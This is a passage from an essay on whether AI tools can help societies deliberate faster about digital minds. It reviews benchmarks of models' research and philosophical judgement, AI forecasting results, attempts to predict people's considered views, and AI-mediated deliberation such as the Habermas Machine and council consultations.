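Both men work on AI professionally and may be unusually willing to experiment with it, and neither says how much time it saved. MacAskill's example also concerns the part of philosophy that is easiest to check. A mathematician can confirm that a formula has the properties MacAskill wants, but MacAskill still has to weigh arguments to decide whether variety is valuable in itself. A model would have to be good at weighing such arguments to prune an argument map.

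### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested models on a similar problem in AI safety research. A researcher with many possible projects has to drop most of them before anyone can know how they would turn out. The test measures whether models can tell which of two project proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

A Claude model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart, so the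 pairs should be fairly easy to judge.

Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Coin tosses for 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Even Opus 5, which Anthropic released later, scored within that range.

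Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more effort, so longer reasoning may close some of the gap.

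The researchers were not very consistent either. Before they talked to each other, they agreed about which proposal was better 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements they felt strongly confident about. They spent 90 minutes scoring a batch of 15 proposals alone and another hour discussing it, or ten minutes per proposal. If judging philosophical arguments is similar, people who want reliable verdicts on a large map will have to discuss the arguments as well as read them, which would take twice the five minutes assumed in the table.

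Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which a tool could easily help with. In 23% they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In another 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, or combined these differently. A debate about digital minds would have plenty of disagreements of these last two kinds, and a better summary of the arguments would not resolve them.

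The test measures agreement with researchers from two organisations, because nobody has carried out the 50 projects to see which were worth doing. A model that disagreed with the researchers because it had better judgement would score lower. Even so, the result is a reason not to leave the pruning to current models. If a model can't tell which project experts consider clearly better, there is little reason to let it decide which half of a moral debate to remove from view.

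### Rating objections

Models do much better at judging individual philosophical arguments. Cooper and Oesterheld's group built their dataset on the idea that people can agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. Nobody knows for certain whether utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, is correct, but most philosophers would agree that cases where it recommends something that seems monstrous are a central objection. They would also agree that puzzles about infinite amounts of well-being are a more peripheral objection, and hardly matter if the utilitarian has limited the theory to finite cases.

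Raters score each objection on how much damage it does, how much of it is correct, how central its target is to the position, and several other qualities, then give it an overall mark between 0 and 1. An argument map needs this sort of judgement at every point.

One example concerns the gap between facts and values. Philosophers often hold that no set of purely factual premises can establish what someone ought to do. The position text offers a supposed counterexample:

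- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9 and called it devastating. A better objection is that the second premise brings in the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave that one 0.95, 1 and 1. Cooper and colleagues describe the model's mistake as fairly typical, in that it reached a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

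In their 2025 results, the researchers compared how models and experts ranked objections to the same text. Each pair that a model put in the wrong order counted as an error, weighted by the difference between the experts' marks for the two objections. Random ranking had an average error of 0.173, compared with 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model they tested. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers suspected this was because developers had trained that ability mainly on mathematics and programming.

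By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 objections to 560 texts. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a combined score for tracking how well models reason about questions that no experiment or proof can settle, and the dataset counts for 60% of it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this part of the score is the correlation between the model's overall marks and the experts' average marks, multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would get about 85.

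Consistency makes up another 20% of the index. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it assigns a 30% chance to current AI systems being conscious but a 40% chance to their being conscious and able to suffer. The test has 567 checks of this kind. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. These cover situations in which someone can predict what the model will do or in which the model meets copies of itself.

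The most a model could expect to score on the index is about 91, because the ceiling is 85 for rating objections and 100 for the other two parts. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had been rising roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Fable 5 already answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling on rating objections in about a year.

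If that happens, models will agree with these experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. That would be useful for mapping arguments, because a model could check thousands of objections overnight and point people to the most damaging. But this level of agreement would still fall short of good philosophical judgement in general. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the objections, so the score partly measures how closely a model matches her views. When the group described the dataset in 2025, they also warned that its AI-written objections were disproportionately weak and their own long ones were almost always strong, so a model could score well just by recognising the style. Consistency is a limited test too, because someone who is certain that no machine can suffer can be perfectly consistent and wrong.

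Rating arguments is also different from reaching a conclusion. The index tests whether a model can tell that an objection to giving every copy a vote is strong, but not whether it can weigh that objection against 20 others and decide on a voting rule. TASTE requires this kind of overall verdict, though on a different subject, which may be one reason models do so much worse on it.

### Tests of moral reasoning

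*MoReBench* (2025) grades how models reason about 1,000 practical moral scenarios, rather than what they decide. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked with care. In others, an AI system has to act on its own, as when a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

The team recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario and 23,018 in all. A criterion might be that good reasoning should mention a particular person's interests or explain how two duties conflict. The experts weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). Reasoning that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100.

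To check that the criteria did not favour one side, the team asked experts to write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The two sets of arguments scored 53 and 55 on average, a difference that could be due to chance. So the test seems able to reward good reasoning whichever conclusion it supports, which would be valuable where people disagree about the answer.

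However, the grading is itself done by a model, which the team chose because it cost about $2 for the trial run, while the best alternative cost $156 and was only slightly more accurate. A checklist also rewards coverage, so a model could score well by mentioning every consideration on the list and still have poor judgement about which of them should decide the case. Longer answers have more chances to meet each criterion, so the team also calculated a version of the score that penalises length.

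*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) aims to test reasoning in a way that doesn't depend on which values a model has. The researchers take encyclopedia articles on three major moral theories and ask models to recover the premises and conclusions of the standard arguments. An argument map depends on this skill, because a system that misstates a premise will attach objections to a claim nobody believes. Since models have probably seen the articles in training, the researchers also examine whether giving them the excerpt makes any difference.

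These tests bear on Dai's disagreement with Shah about whether philosophical ability will keep up with technical ability. On *MoReBench*, neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it reasoned about moral problems. But when Cooper's group first ranked models by how well they rated objections, the order largely matched their general ability. General progress therefore seems to help models assess individual arguments, but the evidence that it improves moral reasoning as a whole is weaker. Dai could also point to TASTE, where Fable 5 did better than newer models.

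*MoReBench* also tested whether models could reason within five moral theories. The models leaned towards Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty, and the paper suggests that this might be a side effect of common training methods. A model with that leaning could prune an argument map unevenly even if it rated most single objections well. Followers of Aristotle, who ask what a person of good character would do, might have a strong case against deleting copied minds at will, but the model could cut it at the third level of the map.

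## Forecasting consequences and predicting what people would conclude

Whether a state should let companies delete copied minds at will depends partly on ethics and partly on what would happen if it stopped them. Suppose a bill would require a court hearing before any deletion. Two members of parliament want to protect digital minds. One thinks there is a 70% chance that the bill would make companies move their servers to a country with no protection, and the other puts the chance at 10%. Each would back the bill if the chance were below 40%. If they both trusted a forecast of 15%, they would both vote for the bill, even if they still disagreed about what a mind is. A third member, who is sure that machines feel nothing, would vote against it whatever the forecast.

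Better forecasts can also help people see which choices are coming. Every month, the parliament could request a forecast of how likely it is that, within two years, companies will start selling digital minds that owners can copy and restore from backup. If the probability rose from 10% to 60%, members would have a reason to debate whether copies should get votes before they debate who should own space.

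AI has already made forecasting much faster. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander described a trial of one system in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting world events, and their AI counterparts are mostly ordinary models such as Claude or ChatGPT, with a program that guides them through a long research process. Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, the system produced an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. A team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. If the team took three weeks, the system was about 6,000 times faster at that step. All three estimates could be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040.

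### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

Counting correct answers is a poor way to measure forecasting, because anyone can predict that the sun will rise. The forecasting website Metaculus therefore compares forecasters on the same questions. Its head-to-head score is

score = 100 × ln(a / b)

where a and b are the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what actually happened. Suppose a team of AI forecasters, or bots, gives a 60% chance that a country will pass a law on digital minds by March, while a team of professionals gives 80%. If the law passes, the bots score 100 × ln(60/80), or about −29. If it fails, they score 100 × ln(40/20), or about +69. If the true chance is 80%, the bots will lose about 9 points per question on average. A single question says very little about who is better, but over many questions the more accurate probabilities should win.

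*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for a team of the ten best bots against Metaculus's professional forecasters. The last column below converts each score into the probability the bots would have given an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 80%.

| Period | Bots' score per question | Bots' equivalent of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
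| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

Two equally good teams would usually differ by more than the summer gap of 0.26 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, as all 274 together scored −12.08.

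The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. It has only about 50 questions, so winning takes luck as well as skill. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that build these bots, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by 20 August a bot was in the lead and bots held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won.

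On another test, ForecastBench, AI had probably matched superforecasters by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not matched the firm's forecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also argues that an AI that relies on market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. Relying on prices is also a problem for forecasts about digital minds, because few markets take bets on their future, so an AI that forecasts well by following prices would have few prices to use.

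AI may not get much further ahead of people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predicted that AI would never meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from The Economist, treats whether such a limit exists as the key question. The scores so far don't settle it. But even if AI forecasts were only as good as the best human ones, a parliament short of time would gain a lot from getting them in five minutes.

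### From months to decades

Most of these contests ask about events a few months away, while the important questions about digital minds often concern decades. Suppose a parliament wants to know who can best predict how children raised partly by digital minds will turn out as adults. It could set a hundred questions about 2046, but it couldn't score any of them until then. A society with four years to decide would have to rely on forecasters' records on other questions.

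Those records may be a poor guide. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Expecting little to change is a sensible starting point for forecasts over two months. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, for example, about two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved to no. But the same assumption could make forecasts badly wrong over a decade that contains a century of technological progress.

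Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI down, with checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. He had hoped for such a treaty, and decided the question was probably outside the range where these systems are reliable. He may be right, but a company that owns digital minds could dismiss an unwelcome forecast on the same grounds.

Lawmakers also need to know what would happen if they acted. In November, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI models about a year earlier on conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?"). The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told him that models had probably improved since, but were still worse than top superforecasters.

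Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the countries most likely to give digital minds rights are those where few companies own any. A forecaster could correctly predict that countries with such rights will have few cases of abuse, even though the rights would do nothing to prevent it. Finding out what the law itself would change requires comparing cases that are alike in everything else that matters. Alexander suggests that AI could do this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations. No human team would attempt that many forecasts, but at $8 each, AI could make them all for about $8,200.

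Nobody can rerun a country's history to see what a different decision would have caused, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This could show whether AI can tell causes from coincidences, at least in a world far simpler than the real one.

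### Misjudging the pace of AI

A society short of time most needs to forecast how much time it has, and people have recently been bad at this. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

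| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025: AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
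| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI would solve a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems |

Todd expected faster progress than most, yet what he thought would take more than four years took about 13 months. A society that misjudged the pace of events by the same ratio might plan for 16 years of debate about digital minds and have only 4.

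He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often predicted something between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also underestimated how quickly test scores can climb once they start rising. On the trend he describes, going from 10% to 20% is as big a step as going from 2% to 4%, so a model can become useful soon after scoring only 4%.

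Forecasters have not always underestimated the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI found that median forecasts of AI's test scores for 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and judged that they got the overall pace about right. Todd was also right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The errors are therefore hard to correct with a simple rule such as doubling every estimate of speed.

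AI has not made forecasting reliable. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A parliament would be wise to prepare for deadlines much earlier than the most likely date.

### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

The members of parliament in the example could agree on every forecast and still disagree. Some researchers have therefore tried to predict people's considered judgements too. Coherent extrapolated volition would do this for all of humanity. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes a far smaller attempt by Owain Evans, then at Oxford, and the research organisation Ought.

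Websites recommend videos largely based on clicks and likes, which take seconds. A student looking for a lecture would rather have the verdict of someone who had spent hours checking its claims, but such verdicts are too expensive to collect by the million. To address this, Evans and colleagues proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow judgements they hadn't collected. Evans's slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe an AI that would choose the action people would approve of most after slow judgement.

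More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgements, in the form of probabilities, on two kinds of question. In one they estimated quantities without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a first answer within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and had three more minutes to settle on a slow judgement. In the other they judged whether politicians' statements were true, and could search the web. The three periods for these questions were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

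The researchers then hid some of the slow judgements and had several algorithms predict them. They scored the predictions by the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower scores are better.

| Prediction method | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, trained with all the other slow judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |
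| Best algorithm, trained with about 3% of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Always predict the correct answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The best algorithm was typically off by about 31 percentage points on estimates, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. On political statements, the error fell only from 37 to 35. The researchers concluded that their data had serious flaws. They had hoped a few extra minutes would change people's answers more, and they could not separate real differences between people from noise.

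The method that did best overall worked from other people's answers to the same question and ignored both the question's content and the person's identity. It therefore could not make predictions for a question that nobody had answered. That would be a severe limitation for questions about digital minds, where many of the important cases are new.

In the last row of the table, a model that had every correct answer, and predicted that people would give it with certainty, did far worse than one that always predicted 50%. People were often unsure or wrong even after thinking, so predicting their conclusions means predicting their mistakes too. An AI that accurately predicted what the public would conclude about machine suffering after a month of study would reproduce whatever errors the public was still making.

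These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2018 the team could not get language models to work well on so little data, but current models encode a great deal of information about what people believe and why. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* examines whether AI can predict what people will consider reasonable, such as how fast to drive on a busy street, which is a related question in law. Those judgements are largely intuitive, so they resemble the quick answers from 2018 more than the slow ones.

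Two of the 2026 tests of philosophical and research judgement come closer to predicting slow judgements, although their designers had other aims. Models do well at matching experts' marks for objections in one test, but badly at matching researchers' choices between project proposals in the other. Neither test gives the model the same person's quick answer first, which was the distinctive part of the 2018 method. The tests also don't involve the months or years that people might need to think about digital minds.

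### A predicted verdict and a reached one

Suppose a much better system existed. A government asks 10,000 citizens for a quick answer on whether deleting an exact copy of a digital mind is killing, and pays 300 of them to study the question for a year. An AI then predicts that 80% of the 10,000 would call it killing if they had all studied it for a year.

There is a respectable case for acting on a prediction of what people would conclude. When an unconscious patient needs treatment at once, doctors may ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. Few people object that the patient has not personally thought through the reasons, because the alternative is to ignore the patient's values. A government that has to decide about deletion within a month could make the same argument about its citizens.

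But relatives usually know the patient's settled views and apply them to a new situation, whereas most citizens have no settled views about copied minds, so the AI would be predicting views they have never held. None of the 9,700 would have worked through the arguments, so they could not explain the verdict to an opponent or notice if a new discovery about machine consciousness undermined it. They would also struggle to apply it to the next case, such as a copy that has run for only ten seconds.

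The AI could give reasons along with its prediction, but examining them would take time, and people would be using the AI as an adviser again. The reasons might also differ from the ones that would have persuaded people. A system can predict from someone's age and quick answers that they will oppose deletion without representing any argument against deletion.

A government that acts on predicted views may also lack public consent. Suppose 55% of citizens would call deletion killing today, and 80% would after a year of study. If the government acts on the 80% figure, it still governs a public in which only 55% hold that view. Owners whom a year of study would have persuaded still hold their current views, and they can vote the government out.

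A prediction about one year of study can be tested, because the government can pay more people to study for a year and see what they conclude. Nobody will observe the outcome of ideal reflection, which is what humanity would think if everyone knew all the relevant facts and had unlimited time, so the head-to-head formula can't be applied without the actual outcome it requires. Good predictions over a week, a month and a year would be encouraging, but people would still have to assume that the pattern continued, even though a new argument in the third year could reverse the conclusion.

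Although an AI's forecast of public opinion in 2046 could eventually be scored, public opinion would be the wrong target if companies had spent the years until then persuading their customers that digital minds enjoy servitude, because an accurate forecast would include the effects of the advertising. To predict what people would conclude under better conditions, someone first has to decide which conditions are better, for example whether they should include years of living with digital minds that a company had trained to deny any feelings. A forecasting record can't settle this, because it is a question about how people ought to reflect.

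Acting on a prediction can also keep people from finding out that it was wrong. If a government permits the deletion of digital minds because an AI predicts that people would come to accept it, citizens may never hold the debate that would have led them to reject it, and the deleted minds cannot take part. Acting on a prediction that people would come to regret deletion is safer, because the government can store the minds while the debate continues.

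## AI tools that help groups deliberate

Suppose a philosopher uses argument maps and forecasts to work out the right rule for deleting digital minds. The rule would bind companies, owners and neighbours who have not followed the reasoning, and some of them will know things the philosopher doesn't. They need to discuss the choice, which is slow even before anyone seeks public consent.

Revising the American rules for allocating donated kidneys took 20 years, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, while the society in the earlier example has 4 years for a harder question. In the early 2000s, critics objected that the kidney rules might be unfair to the elderly and took too little account of medical urgency. After public consultations and many rounds of feedback, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely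 praised it.

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to combine an equal say for everyone, wide participation and careful discussion. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote and allows wide participation, but involves little discussion. A citizens' assembly, in which a small random sample of residents studies a question together, leaves almost everyone out. AI might ease this conflict if it could lead a discussion among thousands of people as well as a good chair leads one among a dozen.

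### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The machine hears from each person privately and then proposes a text that the whole group might accept. If five people used it to discuss whether companies may delete copied minds, a round would go like this:

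1. Each person spends five minutes writing a short opinion.
2. A language model reads the five opinions and drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The five people rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
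6. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. The group ranks those too, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but it does not protect against a group packed with copies of one mind.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups and made one member of each a mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but they were not professionals, so the machine was somewhat better than a motivated amateur. The machine also revised its statements in response to criticism, and in three later sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. Revision also raised the weight of minority opinions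 from 29%, which matched the minority's average share of the group, to 36%.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equal to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share reaching unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. It seemed to rise when groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

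In 60% of rounds, participants reported that their view had not changed. The team also ran an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change. Few people have settled views about copied minds, so for now those views might change as easily as views on prisons did. Once jobs and party loyalties depend on the answer, they could become harder to change, as views on Brexit were.

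The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But a round took about 15 minutes, because people had to read, write and vote. If a human mediator spent four minutes on each of two drafts, a round would last about 23 minutes, so using the machine would make a round only 1.5 times faster.

The machine could save far more time in large groups. A mediator would need about four and a half hours just to read a thousand opinions of average length, which come to 65,000 words. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that a thousand residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. If each stage took 15 minutes, the group could have a shared text in 45 minutes. The researchers warn that this text might be short and bland, and that people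 would find it hard to check whether the machine had made up some of the opinions behind it.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that systems like this speed up the mediator without reducing the work for participants. The paper explores giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. The process would then no longer have to wait for people to deliberate, but citizens would get a verdict they had not reached themselves, as with the predicted verdicts in the previous section.

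### Later experiments with AI facilitators

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 study directly, but other researchers have tested AI in live discussions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked and that pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to share what they knew to find the best one.

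In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the chat. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best. With the facilitator, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. It did not shorten the discussions, as groups exchanged about as many messages either way.

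Members of a panel on digital minds would also each know different things. An engineer might know how often backups fail, and a nurse might know how patients treat their AI companions. A facilitator could help them share this knowledge. But sharing it would not settle whether deleting a copy of a digital mind is killing, whereas in the hiring task the members' combined facts determined the answer.

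*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) compared AI facilitators with human ones. Groups rated the AI higher for drawing out and summarising information, but found it more distracting, and some participants felt rushed. In a charity-allocation experiment, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that participants' preferences among facilitators diverged from their groups' outcomes. The Habermas Machine's 56% preference rate therefore may not mean that it helps groups decide well.

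### Public trials

Camden Council in London was the first council to try Waves, a method that alternates between mass online consultation and a small panel. According to the council's *Who Cares?* (2026), more than 1,200 residents said what mattered most to them about adult social care. A panel of 41 then studied the subject, and 30 of them returned to agree on what residents should be able to expect. Each set of expectations received between 83% and 97% support, above the 73% threshold the panel had chosen for consensus.

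The AI tools contributed less than the organisers had hoped. The council did not use one platform's consensus predictions because it had unresolved technical questions about the feature. It gave up on a platform for self-managing discussions because people found it harder to use than Zoom and facilitators still had to step in. Hardly anyone used a third tool, which answered questions using a set of trusted documents. The panel also had to rush through 71 proposals in ten-minute conversations on the discussion platform. *We Care* (2026), the council's companion report on what residents wanted, treats the resulting ranking as only an early step.

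The whole process took nearly six months, including 12 hours for the panel's final stage, and the results still had to go to the council's cabinet. By the end, 83% of the panel's members said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. That is a much larger change than the Habermas Machine produced in an hour, although the panel had also heard from experts and the two studies asked different questions.

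AI was more useful in Bowling Green, Kentucky, which expects its population to double by 2050. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, describes a month-long online consultation in which nearly 8,000 residents submitted 2,000 ideas and cast over a million votes. AI tools from Jigsaw, a Google research unit, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. They also identified a local theme, that residents did not want their city to become another Nashville. Local leaders surveyed by Jigsaw estimated that the tools saved an average of 28 working days, according to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*. That is about 3% of the working days in 4 years, though a government could save the same amount of time on every question it put to the public.

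Before the platform opened, clergy, teachers and business owners held conversations in living rooms across the area. The organisers believed people would take part only if they were invited by someone they trusted and expected leaders to listen. An AI can summarise a million votes overnight, but it can't replace the experience of opponents dealing honestly with each other over time.

Using AI to speed up a group's deliberation does not speed up ratification of its decision. Lukensmeyer reports that in Fort Collins, Colorado, an assembly of 20 randomly selected residents spent 30 hours over two weekends agreeing on a plan for a former stadium site that the city had argued about for years. A group that wanted a different plan gathered enough signatures to force a public vote. The council put both plans on the November ballot, and the assembly's plan won. An instant AI mediator would have saved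 the residents two weekends, but the city would still have had to wait until November for the vote.

### Checkers, advisers and negotiators

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building other tools for collective decisions now, so that they are in wide use before events speed up. One is an assistant that checks claims and arguments in real time. If a company told a parliamentary hearing that no customer had wanted a deleted mind back, the assistant could find complaints that showed otherwise before the hearing moved on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a 2023 model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effects lasted a couple of months. So AI can change some stubborn factual beliefs quickly, though it could use the same skill to spread false ones.

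*AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) tested a simple AI policy adviser in Kirklees, in northern England. Two groups of residents each spent about three hours developing climate proposals, and one group could question an AI assistant that drew on scientific and council documents. Two council officers and a researcher scored the proposals without knowing which group had written them. On average, they rated the AI-assisted group's proposals about 37% higher.

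The group with the AI assistant produced only 18 proposals, while the group without it produced 24, because consulting the assistant slowed the discussion. The assistant still needed human facilitators to type in the questions and read out the answers. Some members of the assisted group rated their own knowledge lower afterwards, and the facilitators worried that residents might come to trust their own experience less. In one answer, the assistant called the neighbourhood a suburb and then a rural area. There was only one group of each kind, so some of the difference in quality may also have come from who was in each group.

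The last proposal is AI that helps rivals make deals. Suppose two countries would each protect digital minds if the other did, but neither wants to reveal how much its economy depends on them. Each could give the true figure to an AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed terms and then erase everything else, so the countries could find out whether a deal was possible without revealing their figures to each other.

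Such deals may also be easier to make early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country unsure of winning the race to superintelligence should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. A country that has already won has little reason to share. But treaties can take years to negotiate, and they doubt that even superintelligence would shorten this dramatically, so countries may need to start before the best negotiating tools exist.

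### Agreement and moral progress

Suppose the five people discussing copied minds all endorse the statement "Companies should delete copied minds only for good reason and with proper safeguards." One thinks deletion is killing and that there is almost never a good reason for it. Another owns a data centre and thinks a full disk is reason enough. Agreeing on the statement has not brought their views on deletion any closer.

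Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* warns that the Habermas Machine may find a compromise in language without addressing the underlying tensions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives agreement too much importance and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised the concern that people may also accept a statement because they think a machine must be objective, in a letter to Science that MINT Lab summarises in *Letter in Science (2025)*.

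People can sincerely agree without making moral progress, which would mean coming closer to the right answer or at least having better reasons. Five data-centre owners who all came to favour unlimited deletion would score 100 on the agreement measure. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so it may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. It also does not check whether anyone affected is missing from the group, so a statement on deletion will reflect any interests of digital minds only if a human participant happens to care about them.

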